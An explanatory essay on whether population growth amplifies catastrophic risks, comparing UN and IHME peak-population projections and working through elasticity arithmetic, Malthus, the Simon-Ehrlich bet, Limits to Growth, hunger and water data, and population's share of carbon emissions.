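# Population growth as an amplifier of catastrophic risk, and the reliability of peak-population projections

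## What the claim says and what the United Nations projects

The world's population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to more than 8 billion in the early 2020s. Some researchers who study catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of an event that would severely harm human welfare worldwide, regard this growth as a risk amplifier, a condition that makes another catastrophe more likely or more severe without being a catastrophe itself. In their view, a larger population may increase the likelihood or severity of a food crisis, a pandemic, a war or dangerous global warming.

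How much the idea matters depends on how strongly population amplifies each hazard and on how many people there will be. The usual authority on population numbers is the United Nations Population Division, which publishes its estimates and projections in a series called World Population Prospects. The latest edition, from 2024, projects that world population will peak in the mid-2080s. Another often-cited projection, from a different institute, puts the peak in the 2060s.

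### Birth rates and the slowing of growth

Population growth has been slowing for half a century. *Population growth*, a summary by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm of its own researchers' work, puts the fastest growth at around 2% a year, in the 1960s, and the present rate at around 1%. The world now has 8.2 billion people, so 1% growth adds about 80 million a year, at least as many as 2% added in the 1960s, when the population was between 3 and 4 billion. If the population kept growing by 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years and reach some 17.5 billion in 2100. No major forecaster expects this, because women are having fewer children.

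The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's age-specific birth rates. Demographers calculate it by adding up a single year's birth rates for women at each age, from roughly 15 to 49, so it doesn't describe any actual generation of women. When many women postpone having children, the rate drops for a while even if they end up with as many as their mothers had. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the global rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990.

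Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 births per woman where few children die and higher elsewhere. It is above 2 because a population replaces itself through its daughters, and women bear about 1.05 boys for every girl. A woman therefore needs about 2.05 children to have one daughter on average, and more to make up for daughters who die before they finish their childbearing years. If 98% of daughters survive those years, replacement takes 2.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 2.09 births, and if 85% survive, it takes 2.41.

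More than half of all countries now have a fertility rate below 2.1 births per woman, and two thirds of the world's people live in them. In nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, the rate is under 1.4. More than one country in ten has a rate of four or more, and most of these are in sub-Saharan Africa. The United Nations expects the global average to reach 2.1 in the late 2040s. Population would keep rising for more than three decades after that, largely because so many people are still young, an effect demographers call population momentum.

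### The 2024 projection

A projection calculates the population that would follow from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration, while a forecast predicts what will happen. The difference is clearest when nobody expects the assumptions to come true. For example, UN demographers have calculated what would happen if birth rates jumped at once to replacement level in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked. Even then, the group's population would start to shrink after 2040 because its people are already old. For China and South Korea, the United Nations puts the chance of a return to 2.1 births per woman within 30 years at 0.1% or less. The calculation is still useful because it separates the effect of an old population from the effect of few births.

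The figure that newspapers quote comes from the UN's medium scenario, which takes the median of many simulated futures. Although the UN calls this a projection, it attaches probabilities to the result and presents the medium scenario as the most likely course, so readers can fairly judge it as a forecast.

In that scenario, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls by about 1% to 10.2 billion by 2100. For assessing risk, the late century therefore looks like a plateau at slightly more than 10 billion people. The United Nations gives an 80% chance that the population will peak before the end of the century, compared with its estimate of about 30% a decade earlier, and considers a peak between the mid-2060s and 2100 likely.

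Population trends differ widely between countries. The 63 countries and areas that have already peaked hold 28% of the world's people, and the United Nations projects that their combined population will fall by 14% over the next thirty years, including a loss of 204 million in China. Another 48, with 10% of the world's people, are projected to peak by 2054 and to grow by about 5% before then. The remaining 126 are likely to grow by 38% over the same period, and the population is likely to double in nine of them, including Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Niger and Somalia. The size and date of the world's peak depend heavily on this last group, which includes the countries where fertility is still highest.

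### Where the 2060s date comes from

The projection of a peak in the 2060s comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), not the United Nations. IHME is a health research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle that makes its own population forecasts with its own model of fertility. The study behind the projection, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* by Vollset, Goren and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2020. In its announcement, IHME gave a peak of around 9.7 billion in 2064 and a decline to about 8.8 billion by 2100. Its peak is about twenty years earlier than the UN's and 0.6 billion lower, and its figure for 2100 is 1.4 billion lower.

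No recent UN edition has projected a central peak in the 2060s either. The 2013 edition projected about 700 million more people in 2100 than the current one does. The 2019 edition projected about 10.9 billion in 2100, with growth ending only around then. The advocacy group Population Connection reports that the 2022 edition put the peak at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition put it at 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN's date has been moving earlier, but it is still two decades later than IHME's.

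The 2060s appear in UN figures in two other ways, and either may contribute to the confusion. The mid-2060s are the start of the period in which the UN thinks the population is likely to peak. The medium scenario also reaches 10 billion people at about that time, in 2061 according to *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections*, by the British campaign group Population Matters. In that scenario, the population then grows slowly for more than twenty years before it peaks.

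In October 2026, the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition of its projections as its flagship report. The UN updates them every two years, according to *Peak global population and other key findings* (Our World in Data, 2024), so a new edition was due in July 2026, but it did not appear. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (The Overpopulation Project, 2026) reported that the UN had postponed it to 2027, partly because of cuts in foreign aid. The Overpopulation Project is an advocacy group that wants slower population growth, and the UN has not confirmed the new date on its main population page.

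Aid cuts could affect the quality of the next edition as well as its timing. Many poor countries do not register births and deaths reliably, and most of the remaining population growth will happen in these countries. The best evidence on fertility there often comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that went offline when the United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025. The Overpopulation Project notes that an international association of demographers has revived the programme, but expects surveys to become less frequent.

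### The amplifier claim

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2022*, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation's yearly survey of threats, contains a careful version of the claim. In its chapter on global population size, Martin Kolk, Gustaf Arrhenius, Malcolm Fairbrother and Joe Roussos of the Institute for Futures Studies argue that a larger population will, other things being equal, put more stress on most ecological systems and may harm human welfare, especially that of future generations. They add that population can interact with other global risks, and their main example is ecological collapse.

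The four researchers think population growth is an existential risk only in a weaker sense, which covers anything that may contribute to destroying humanity's long-term potential. They do not count it as one in the strict sense, a threat of early extinction for intelligent life that began on Earth. They also write that more people alone will neither leave the world unable to feed everyone nor put present civilisation at risk. But they warn that if the population grows faster than societies can adapt, people may face very hard trade-offs between material welfare, fairness and the preservation of nature, and may do irreparable harm to the biosphere.

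They write that demographers can forecast population well for the near future, but that scientists disagree far more about the effects of growth. Most researchers expect very large populations to cause harm, though opinion is more divided about the nearer term. The chapter gives reasons to think population growth amplifies risk, but it does not estimate how much any particular risk rises with population.

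The chapter is unclear about where the harmful side effects of growth lie. An early passage places them mainly in poorer countries, since most of the growth will happen there, but a later one places most of them, for this century, in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The two passages are consistent only if the first is about who suffers from local pressure on land, schools and political order, and the second is about whose consumption damages the planet. A policy aimed at the first problem would concentrate on births in poor countries, while one aimed at the second would concentrate on consumption in rich ones.

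The chapter also relies on older numbers. It uses the UN's 2019 edition, with a median of about 10.9 billion for 2100, and calls it nearly certain that the population will grow substantially over the century. The 2024 edition still projects a population 24% larger in 2100 than in 2024. IHME's forecast of 8.8 billion implies growth of only about 7% from 2024, and it is doubtful that 7% counts as substantial.

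United Nations demographers similarly write that population growth tends to amplify environmental pressures because it adds to total demand for food, housing, infrastructure and services. In a footnote they add that a sustainable future "hinges more on human behaviours than on human numbers". The two statements are consistent, since growth can add to environmental damage even if behaviour adds more.

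Campaigners often go further. Some list population growth as a catastrophic threat in its own right, alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and food insecurity, and hold that it makes every other threat on the list worse. This version has two weaknesses. If growth does its harm through food shortages and climate change, a list that includes all three counts some of the same harm twice. The claim that growth worsens every other threat also needs separate evidence for each one, since evidence that more people strain the food supply does little to show that more people raise the odds of nuclear war.

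### Five things that "population" can mean

Governments disagree about what the population problem is. In 2016, according to the Global Challenges Foundation report, 42% of countries wanted to lower their birth rates and 28% wanted to raise them. Among African countries, 83% wanted lower fertility, while 66% of European countries wanted higher fertility and none wanted lower. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because "population" can refer to at least five different quantities.

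Most of the headlines are about population size, the number of people. Size matters most where each person adds a similar amount to a shared total, such as the demand for staple food.

The growth rate is the speed at which that number changes. A country whose population doubles in thirty years grows by about 2.3% a year, and it has to double its classrooms, clinics and jobs in that time to keep the same number per person, while a country of the same size with a stable population does not. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the UN's 2022 edition described rapid growth as "both a cause and a consequence" of slow development. One of its examples was that teaching ever more children takes resources away from other uses. The chapter's condition that growth must not outpace societies' ability to adapt is also about speed.

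Population density can rise even where the total population does not. About a third of humanity lived in urban areas in 1950, more than half does today, and the UN expects that around two thirds will by 2050. The UN Population Division's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) uses national totals from the 2024 medium scenario but analyses city density and built-up land per person separately. Two projections with the same world total could therefore involve very different living conditions.

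Age structure is the mix of young and old people in a population. A young population keeps growing after birth rates fall, and an old one has fewer workers for each retired person. The Global Challenges Foundation authors point out that people who worry about population decline usually have age structure in mind rather than the smaller total. The United Nations projects that people aged 65 or older will outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s, some years before the population peaks.

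Arguments about population often include consumption per person without saying so, although it is strictly an economic quantity. The total demand on a resource is the number of people multiplied by what each one uses. If consumption per person grew by 1.5% a year for sixty years while the population rose from 8.2 to 10.3 billion, total consumption would roughly triple. Population would account for a factor of 1.26 and consumption per person for a factor of 2.44. Most of the population growth will also take place in poor countries, where each person consumes little.

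The growth rate, size and average age of the world's population do not peak together. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and reaches zero when the population is largest. The average age goes on rising after that. A risk that depends on the speed of growth should therefore ease for the world as a whole as the population peak approaches, while a risk that depends on size would be worst at the peak. The date of the peak therefore matters much more for risks that depend on size.

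### A yardstick for amplification

To compare hazards as different as famine and war, it helps to have one measure of how strongly each responds to population. Economists use elasticity for this: the percentage change in a risk or harm that goes with a 1% change in population. If the elasticity stays the same throughout, the rule is

R₁ / R₀ = (N₁ / N₀)^ε

where N₀ and N₁ are the population at the start and the end, R₀ and R₁ are the risk at those two times, and ε is the elasticity. Growth from 8.2 to 10.3 billion is an increase of 26%.

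| Change in population | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 8.2 to 10.3 billion (+26%) | +12% | +26% | +58% |
| World, 8.2 to 9.7 billion (+18%) | +9% | +18% | +40% |
| A country that doubles (+100%) | +41% | +100% | +300% |

An elasticity of 1 fits a harm to which every person adds the same amount. An elasticity of 2 fits a harm that depends on the number of possible pairs of people, which grows with the square of the population. An elasticity of 0.5 means that each additional person adds less than the one before. The elasticity could also be negative for some risks if a larger population produced more vaccines or better crops. At −0.5, growth to 10.3 billion would cut a risk by about 11%.

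The second row of the table compares IHME's peak with the UN's count for 2024. If risk is proportional to population, it rises 26% by the UN's peak and 18% by IHME's. Uncertainty about the elasticity makes a larger difference, since the increase at the UN's peak ranges from 12% to 58% depending on the elasticity assumed. For the world as a whole, the date and height of the peak therefore matter less than how strongly population affects each hazard. In a country whose population doubles, risk increases much more at any of these elasticities.

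Elasticities of total harm are easy to misread. If a disease kills the same share of people whatever the size of the population, total deaths have an elasticity of 1, but each person's risk does not change. The elasticity of the risk per person is the elasticity of the total minus 1. If population affects both the probability of a disaster and its severity, the two elasticities add. For example, if the chance of a war had an elasticity of 0.5 and the death toll an elasticity of 1, expected deaths would have an elasticity of 1.5 and would rise by 41% by the time population reached the UN's projected peak. A percentage increase is also hard to interpret without the starting level. A 2% chance that rises by 58% becomes a chance of about 3.2%.

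The yardstick assumes that everything except population stays the same, which is never true, but past growth allows a rough check. Between 1900 and 2024 the population grew about fivefold. That growth alone would have multiplied a risk by 2.3 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 26 at an elasticity of 2. Anyone who proposes an elasticity of 2 for a hazard that rose less than 26-fold, or fell, therefore has to explain what offset the effect of population growth.

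## Food, water and minerals

Food shortage is the oldest reason for thinking that population growth is dangerous, and two centuries of food forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### Malthus and Boserup

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Malthus wrote that unchecked population doubled every 25 years, growing about 2.8% a year, as it had in the United States, where land was plentiful. He argued that food could not keep up, because once farmers had ploughed the good land they could add only so much to each harvest. As a generous upper limit, he allowed that Britain might raise its output every 25 years by as much as it produced in 1798. He took the population as seven million and supposed that there was just enough food for them.

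| Years from the start | Population (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

After a century, 77 million people would have nothing to eat. The pattern doesn't depend on the starting numbers. Population doubles in every period, while the same fixed addition raises the harvest by 100% in the first period but only 25% in the fourth.

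Malthus expected hunger, and the fear of it, to stop Britain's population growing long before it reached 112 million on those terms. When there are more workers than jobs, wages fall and food prices rise, so the poor put off marriage and struggle to raise children, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers, break new ground and manure old fields, until food is as plentiful as before. Couples then marry earlier and the cycle starts again. On this account most people never stay better off for long, because population grows wherever there is food to support it.

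That last premise failed from the late nineteenth century, when women in countries that grew richer had fewer children even though there was more food to feed them.

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that the number of people determines farming methods, whereas Malthus had mostly taken the methods as given and asked how many people they could feed. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and leave it to regrow for twenty years or more. As the population becomes denser, they return to each plot sooner, eventually every year, and in the most crowded places they grow two or three crops a year. Each step yields more food per hectare but takes more work, since farmers have to weed, plough, manure and irrigate land that used to recover by itself. Even farmers who know how to do this have little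 reason to until land becomes scarce.

Boserup's mechanism has limits. She expected output per hour of work to fall at first, so a growing population might have to work harder to eat as well as before. Farmers also need time, water, a source of nutrients and confidence that they will keep the land they improve. Whether Malthus or Boserup better describes a place depends largely on whether its farmers have these things and how fast its population is growing.

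### How forecasts of scarcity fared

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich revived Malthus's fears in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed large numbers in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, but far fewer than Ehrlich predicted. India, one of the countries he was most pessimistic about, raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, after farmers in the irrigated north planted short-stemmed varieties that could take heavy doses of fertiliser without falling over.

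The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich had made a basic error by overlooking how people respond when scarcity raises a resource's price. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, Simon expected them to consume less, search for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle until the price fell below its starting level. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on this and let him pick the resources. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men put a notional $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

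The result depended heavily on the decade. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet with the same basket for every ten-year span from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 spans, with an average gain of 10.5%, but the 1980s were among his fifteen worst. He would also have won 59% of the 25-year spans. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately by calendar decade and found a nearly even split. She also found that real prices had hardly changed since 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

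The two findings are compatible because an equal stake in each metal favours whoever bets on rising prices. Suppose one metal doubles in price over ten years while another halves, and both return to their starting prices over the next ten. A basket with $200 in each metal at the start of either decade is worth $500 at the end of it, a gain of 25%. Ehrlich can therefore win most of the bets when prices swing widely around a flat trend. The flat trend matters more than the number of bets won for judging the effect of population growth. Population grew fivefold after 1900 and demand for these metals grew far more, with no lasting rise in their prices.

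*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a more elaborate case. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model, World3, for a think tank called the Club of Rome. In the model, population, industry, farming, raw materials and pollution affect one another. In its standard run, more people and more factories use up the best deposits. Industry then has to put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farms, schools and clinics. Food production collapses, and eventually population does too. When the team doubled the stock of raw materials, pollution caused the collapse instead. The downturn comes after 2000 in all the book's scenarios, though critics often accused the team of predicting that resources would run out by 1990.

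Nearly fifty years later, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared four scenarios from a revised version of the model with real data on ten variables. Counting ties, a scenario with very rapid technical progress gave the closest match on seven variables, one with doubled resources on six, the standard run on four, and one in which societies deliberately limit births and industrial output on three. In the two best-fitting scenarios, growth in food and industrial output stops within about a decade of 2020. Output then collapses in the doubled-resources scenario and declines more gently in the rapid-technology one.

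This is weak support for the model. The scenarios barely diverge before 2020, as Herrington acknowledges, so data up to then could hardly favour one of them. The model was also too pessimistic about the variables that matter most for hunger. In all four scenarios it had 10–15% less food per person than the real world and a death rate 6–15% too high. Over the last five years compared, its food per person moved in the opposite direction from the data.

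Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tuned the parameters of the World3 model to fit the data better. Total error fell by 18%, but the fit for food per person became slightly worse. The recalibrated model still collapses in the coming decade, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that World3 contained no prices, so nothing in it pushed people towards substitutes as a material ran short. The modellers replied that even their scenarios with very fast technical progress ended in decline. That result would be evidence about the world only if the model had the right limits in it.

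Ehrlich, who died in 2026 aged 93, never gave up the argument. He co-wrote a recent paper, led by the ecologist Corey Bradshaw, which estimates that Earth can support only about 2.5 billion people in the long term. According to the writer Julian Cribb, the paper also projects a peak of 11 to 12 billion by the 2070s, higher and earlier than the UN's. Farmers already feed more than 8 billion people, but according to the paper they do so by running down soils, water and fossil fuels. The 2.5 billion figure depends on how people now use those resources, so it is not a fixed limit.

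### The record on food

World cereal yields have tripled since 1961, from about 1.35 tonnes per hectare to more than 4, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The land under cereals grew by only about a seventh. As a result, the harvest grew about 3.5-fold while the population grew 2.6-fold. Food supplies rose from around 2,200 kilocalories per person per day to nearly 3,000, and cropland per person roughly halved.

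Malthus was closer to the truth about harvests than these totals suggest. He expected them to grow linearly, and yields have risen by a fairly steady 45 to 50 kilograms per hectare each year. That was an increase of more than 3% a year in the early 1960s and is about 1% now. The gap he predicted between food and population never opened because population has also grown by a roughly constant number of people a year for decades.

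Famine has become much rarer. Alex de Waal, who studies famines at Tufts University, estimates that great famines killed more than 900,000 people a year on average in the century after 1870, and about 75,000 a year since 1980, although there have been far more people to feed. The worst famine of the twentieth century, in China from 1959 to 1961, resulted from government policy, and war led to the recent famines in Sudan and Gaza.

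Chronic hunger has been harder to reduce. In 2025 about 645 million people did not get enough to eat, according to the UN agencies' annual hunger report (summarised by UNICEF, 2026). That was 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.6% in 2022. The agencies expect between 510 and 520 million hungry people in 2030, up to 17 million more than they projected before this year's conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy and fertiliser prices.

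Africa now has more hungry people than Asia for the first time. Raja (2026), reporting on the findings for the Third World Network, writes that since 2010 the number has risen from 171 million to 309 million in Africa and fallen from 396 million to 292 million in Asia. Africa's population grew from about 1.05 billion to 1.55 billion over those years, and the hungry share rose from about 16% to 20%. Had the share stayed at 16%, about 250 million Africans would be hungry today. Population growth alone therefore accounts for about 80 million of the 138 million increase, and the rise in the hungry share accounts for the rest.

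At the report's launch, in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026), the FAO's chief economist put population growth at about 2.3% a year in Africa and 0.6% in Asia. Africa's rate is not far below the 2.8% that Malthus assumed for unchecked population growth. The share of Africans who are hungry fell from 20.3% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, a relative fall of 1.5%. Because the population grew faster than that, the number of hungry people did not fall. Torero also blamed conflict and economic shocks for Africa's hunger.

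### More people or richer diets

Demand for food grows partly because there are more people and partly because each person eats more or richer food. *A meta-analysis of projected global food demand* (van Dijk, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies of future food demand. According to van Dijk's summary of the results, total demand rises by 35–56% between 2010 and 2050 across five scenarios. In the UN's medium scenario, population grows by about 38% over the same period. At the top of the demand range, population growth therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the increase and richer diets for the rest. This split is approximate because each scenario has its own population path.

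The split between population growth and higher consumption per person as sources of growing food demand varies a great deal with income. In its 2025 farm outlook with the FAO, the OECD expected consumption of farm and fish products to grow by 13% by 2034, nearly all of it in low- and middle-income countries. Half of the growth in middle-income countries comes from each person consuming more, while three quarters of the growth in low-income countries comes from population growth. According to FreshFruitPortal's *FAO Outlook 2026-2035*, China, long the largest source of new demand, will account for only 13% of the growth to 2035, because its people already eat well and their number is falling.

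Food supply looks able to keep up with population growth. The OECD (2026) expects cereal production to reach a record 3.22 billion tonnes. That is about a kilogram, or 3,400 kilocalories, a day for each of the 8.9 billion people the UN expects in 2035, which is more than most people need even without other food. But in the previous edition's projections for 2034, as reported in Dairy News Today's *OECD-FAO Outlook for 2025–2034*, people eat only 40% of the cereals directly, while animals eat 33% and the rest goes to biofuels and other industrial uses. That edition has yields rising by 0.9% a year and harvested area by only 0.14%. In the OECD's *Agricultural and food markets trends and prospects*, which covers the decade to 2035, productivity keeps pace with demand and real food prices stay broadly stable.

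Prices also show why gradual growth does less damage than a sudden shock. When demand rises by some percentage and nothing else changes, the price rises by roughly

% change in price = % change in demand / (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which farmers raise output when the price goes up by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut back. Within a single season both are small. If s is 0.1 and d is 0.05, a 1% jump in demand raises the price by nearly 7%, and a harvest 1% short does about the same. Over ten or twenty years farmers can invest and buyers can change their habits, so s might be 0.6 and d 0.3, and the same 1% raises the price by about 1.1%. Better seeds and methods can then cancel the rise altogether. Population growth is slow and predictable, which gives farmers that time.

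The number of people who go hungry depends less on total food demand or population size than on incomes and how evenly they are distributed. In van Dijk's summary, the number at risk of hunger in 2050 ranges from 91% below the 2010 level to 8% above it, or up to 30% above it when climate change is included.

### Groundwater, soil and water per person

After losing the first bet, Ehrlich offered Simon another, jointly with the climatologist Stephen Schneider. They listed 15 trends they expected to get worse, among them cropland per person, the ocean fish catch per person, tropical forest and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he considered these only indirect measures of how people lived. If he had accepted, he would have lost on 11 of the 15. Hardly any of the 15 trends involve something whose price rises as it runs short.

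Groundwater is the clearest example. India pumps more of it than any other country, mostly for irrigation. Using satellites that measure small changes in gravity, Matthew Rodell of NASA and colleagues estimated that Rajasthan, Punjab and Haryana lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. Punjab pumps out about 1.6 times as much each year as its aquifers can replace. The arithmetic of such overdraft can produce a high elasticity. If N people each cause w of pumping and nature puts back R, the yearly loss is Nw − R, and its elasticity with respect to population is

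ε = Nw / (Nw − R)

Population growth does not deplete an aquifer as long as pumping stays below natural recharge. When pumping is 1.6 times recharge, the elasticity of the depletion rate with respect to pumping is 1.6 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.7, so 10% more pumping would deplete the aquifer 27% faster.

In Punjab, however, local population explains little of the groundwater pumping. The state gives farmers free electricity for their pumps, and the national government buys their rice at guaranteed prices. As a result, farmers grow rice for the rest of India in a fairly dry region, though the crop needs a lot of water. Charging for electricity or buying other crops instead would save water regardless of the state's population.

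Water per person is a simpler measure, though it can mislead. If a country's rivers and aquifers renew at a constant rate, doubling its population halves the water available per person. Hydrologists commonly define water stress as less than 1,700 cubic metres per person per year and scarcity as less than 1,000. Based on FAO estimates of renewable water and the UN's 2024 population figures, India has about 1,300 cubic metres per person, Pakistan a little under 1,000, Niger about 1,250 and Burkina Faso less than 600. Niger's population is likely to double within thirty years, which would reduce its water per person to about 630 cubic metres.

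These figures describe a real limit for Pakistan, which already withdraws most of its renewable water, chiefly from the Indus and the aquifers beneath it. Niger uses only a small part of its supply. Most of its farmers depend on rain that varies widely from year to year, and they lack wells, pumps, reservoirs and the money to build them. In a dry year, a Nigerien farmer's harvest depends more on whether there is a working well nearby than on the national average water supply. Population growth makes this infrastructure harder to fund, because the same public budget has to serve more people every year.

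Soil renews even more slowly. The geologist David Montgomery has estimated that ploughed fields lose soil ten to a hundred times as fast as it forms. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, farmers have shortened fallows as Boserup described, but often without the manure or fertiliser needed to replace them, so each harvest takes out more nutrients than farmers put back. Cereal yields there are still well under half the world average, and much of the growth in output has come from ploughing more land, which has harmed wildlife and forests.

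Crowding has sometimes led people to take better care of their land. In Machakos, a hilly district of Kenya, the population grew more than fivefold between the 1930s and 1990. *More People, Less Erosion*, a book by Mary Tiffen, Michael Mortimore and Francis Gichuki, reports that erosion fell over that period and the value of farm output per person roughly tripled, as families built terraces, kept livestock in pens for the manure and planted trees. Machakos also had secure land rights and a large market nearby in Nairobi, which many crowded districts lack.

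Trade and prices protect people less in such places, partly because water is too heavy to ship in the amounts that farming needs. A tonne of wheat takes a thousand tonnes of water or more to grow. Dry countries can import the wheat instead, as Egypt does, but only if they earn enough abroad to pay for it. Prices also give little early sign that a shared aquifer is running low. A farmer who pumps less leaves more for the neighbours, so each has a reason to pump while there is still water, and the cost of pumping may rise noticeably only when the wells are already deep. Higher food prices hurt poor households most. A rich household eats out less often, while a poor one that spends half its income on food may skip meals.

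### How strongly population amplifies scarcity

The elasticity of scarcity with respect to population looks close to zero for metals, judging by a century of flat prices. It is harder to estimate for food, because simple comparisons mix the effect of population with everything else that changed. Between 2010 and 2025 the world's population grew by about 17% and the number of hungry people by about 6%, a ratio of roughly 0.3. The ratio was about 1.7 in Africa and about −2 in Asia, where hunger fell while population grew. These figures show that incomes, wars and policy can outweigh the effect of population in either direction.

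An elasticity of global hunger to population between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable, given that farming has time to adjust. Population growth to the UN's projected peak would then raise the number of hungry people by at most about 12%, other things being equal, and growth to IHME's lower peak would raise it by less. Both increases are smaller than the fall of about a fifth expected between 2025 and 2030 alone.

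In low-income countries with fast population growth, an elasticity of 1 to 1.5 between population and the number of hungry people is more plausible. Population growth accounts for most of the new demand for food there, yields are low, and many governments can't easily pay for imports. At 1.5, a country whose population doubled would have about 2.8 times as many hungry people unless something else improved. Depletion of overdrawn aquifers can respond more strongly to population growth, but only to the extent that growth increases pumping.

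The low global figure also depends on grain moving freely between countries. In late 2007 and early 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers. The world price roughly tripled within months, although the rice harvest had not failed.

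## Climate change and loss of nature

The atmosphere is a shared resource, like a shared aquifer, and most people and companies pay nothing for the carbon dioxide (CO₂) they release into it. No rising price pushes them to cut back as the gas builds up, so the adjustments that kept metals cheap while the population grew fivefold hardly work for CO₂ emissions.

### The emissions identity

Most estimates of population's part in global warming start from an equation that the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya made popular:

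CO₂ emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's emissions from fossil fuels at 38.2 billion tonnes. With rounded values for the other terms, the equation reads

8.3 billion people × $21,500 × 3.6 megajoules per dollar × 59.5 grams per megajoule ≈ 38.2 billion tonnes

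or about 4.6 tonnes per person. Suppose that over the next sixty years the population grows by 24%, to the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion. Income per person rises by 1.5% a year and energy per dollar falls by 1.5% a year, so those two changes almost cancel. If energy stays as carbon-heavy as it is now, emissions reach about 47 billion tonnes, which is 9 billion more than they would be without population growth. If CO₂ per unit of energy falls by 3% a year instead, emissions drop to about 7.5 billion tonnes, and population growth accounts for only 1.5 billion of them.

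The equation is true whatever causes emissions, because the terms cancel. Population times income per person is income, income times energy per unit of income is energy, and so on until only CO₂ remains. The equation would still hold if it used the number of bicycles instead of the number of people, and income per bicycle instead of income per person, but halving the number of bicycles would not halve emissions.

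The terms may also affect one another. In *People and Planet*, a report from the Earth4All modelling project, Callegari and Stoknes (2023) object that such identities count people as consumers but ignore what they do as workers and inventors. If slower population growth made each person richer, for example, extra consumption would offset some of the emissions savings.

### Population and emissions in past data

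Researchers test for a causal effect by giving each term its own exponent and estimating the exponents from many countries' records. The exponent on population is its elasticity. Liddle (2015), in *What Are the Carbon Emissions Elasticities for Income and Population*, found that published estimates ranged from 0.69 to 2.75. One reason for the spread is that population, income and emissions have all risen for decades in most countries, and two rising series can look closely related when neither affects the other. Liddle used methods designed for such data on 80 countries from 1971 to 2011. The estimates for population were also unstable, but the elasticity was probably no different from 1 in either rich or poorer countries. A review by O'Neill, Liddle and colleagues (2012), *Demographic change and carbon dioxide emissions*, likewise concluded that emissions respond almost in proportion to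 population.

Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions*, found a stronger effect. In their data for 1950–2010, a 1% larger population was associated with 1.36% more emissions, while 1% higher income per person was associated with only 0.20% more. Taken literally, this means a country could cut its population growth by one point, raise its income per person by almost 7% and still emit less. But they compared changes from one year to the next, and Liddle warns that this method captures short-run responses, so it may miss emissions from investments that take longer to follow a rise in income, such as new factories.

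Because fertility also changes incomes and the age structure, Casey and Galor put their regression estimates into an economic model of Nigeria and compared the UN's medium and low fertility projections. In the model, lower fertility reduced Nigeria's yearly emissions by 10% by 2055 and 35% by 2100, and raised income per person by 15% by 2100. The 35% reduction is large, but Nigeria now emits little more than half a tonne of CO₂ per person.

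### Models of slower growth

The best-known global estimate comes from *Global demographic trends and future carbon emissions* (O'Neill, Dalton and colleagues, 2010). Its model divided the world into nine regions and sorted households by age, size and whether they lived in a city. According to UCAR's *Population trends* (2010), the team used household surveys from 34 countries, covering 61% of the world's people, to estimate how much each type of household worked and what it bought. City households in developing countries worked more productively and consumed more, which raised projected emissions by up to 25% in some of those countries. Ageing lowered projected emissions by up to 20% in some industrial countries.

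The team then compared the UN's population paths of the time. These reached slightly less than 8 billion people in 2050 on the slow path, 9.1 billion on the middle one and nearly 10.5 billion on the fast one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Slowing population* (2010). Following the slow path rather than the middle one would provide 16–29% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050 to avoid dangerous warming, and would lower fossil-fuel emissions by 41% by the end of the century. Scientific American's *Will Birth Control Solve Climate Change* gives the reduction in 2050 as at least 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or about 5 billion tonnes of CO₂.

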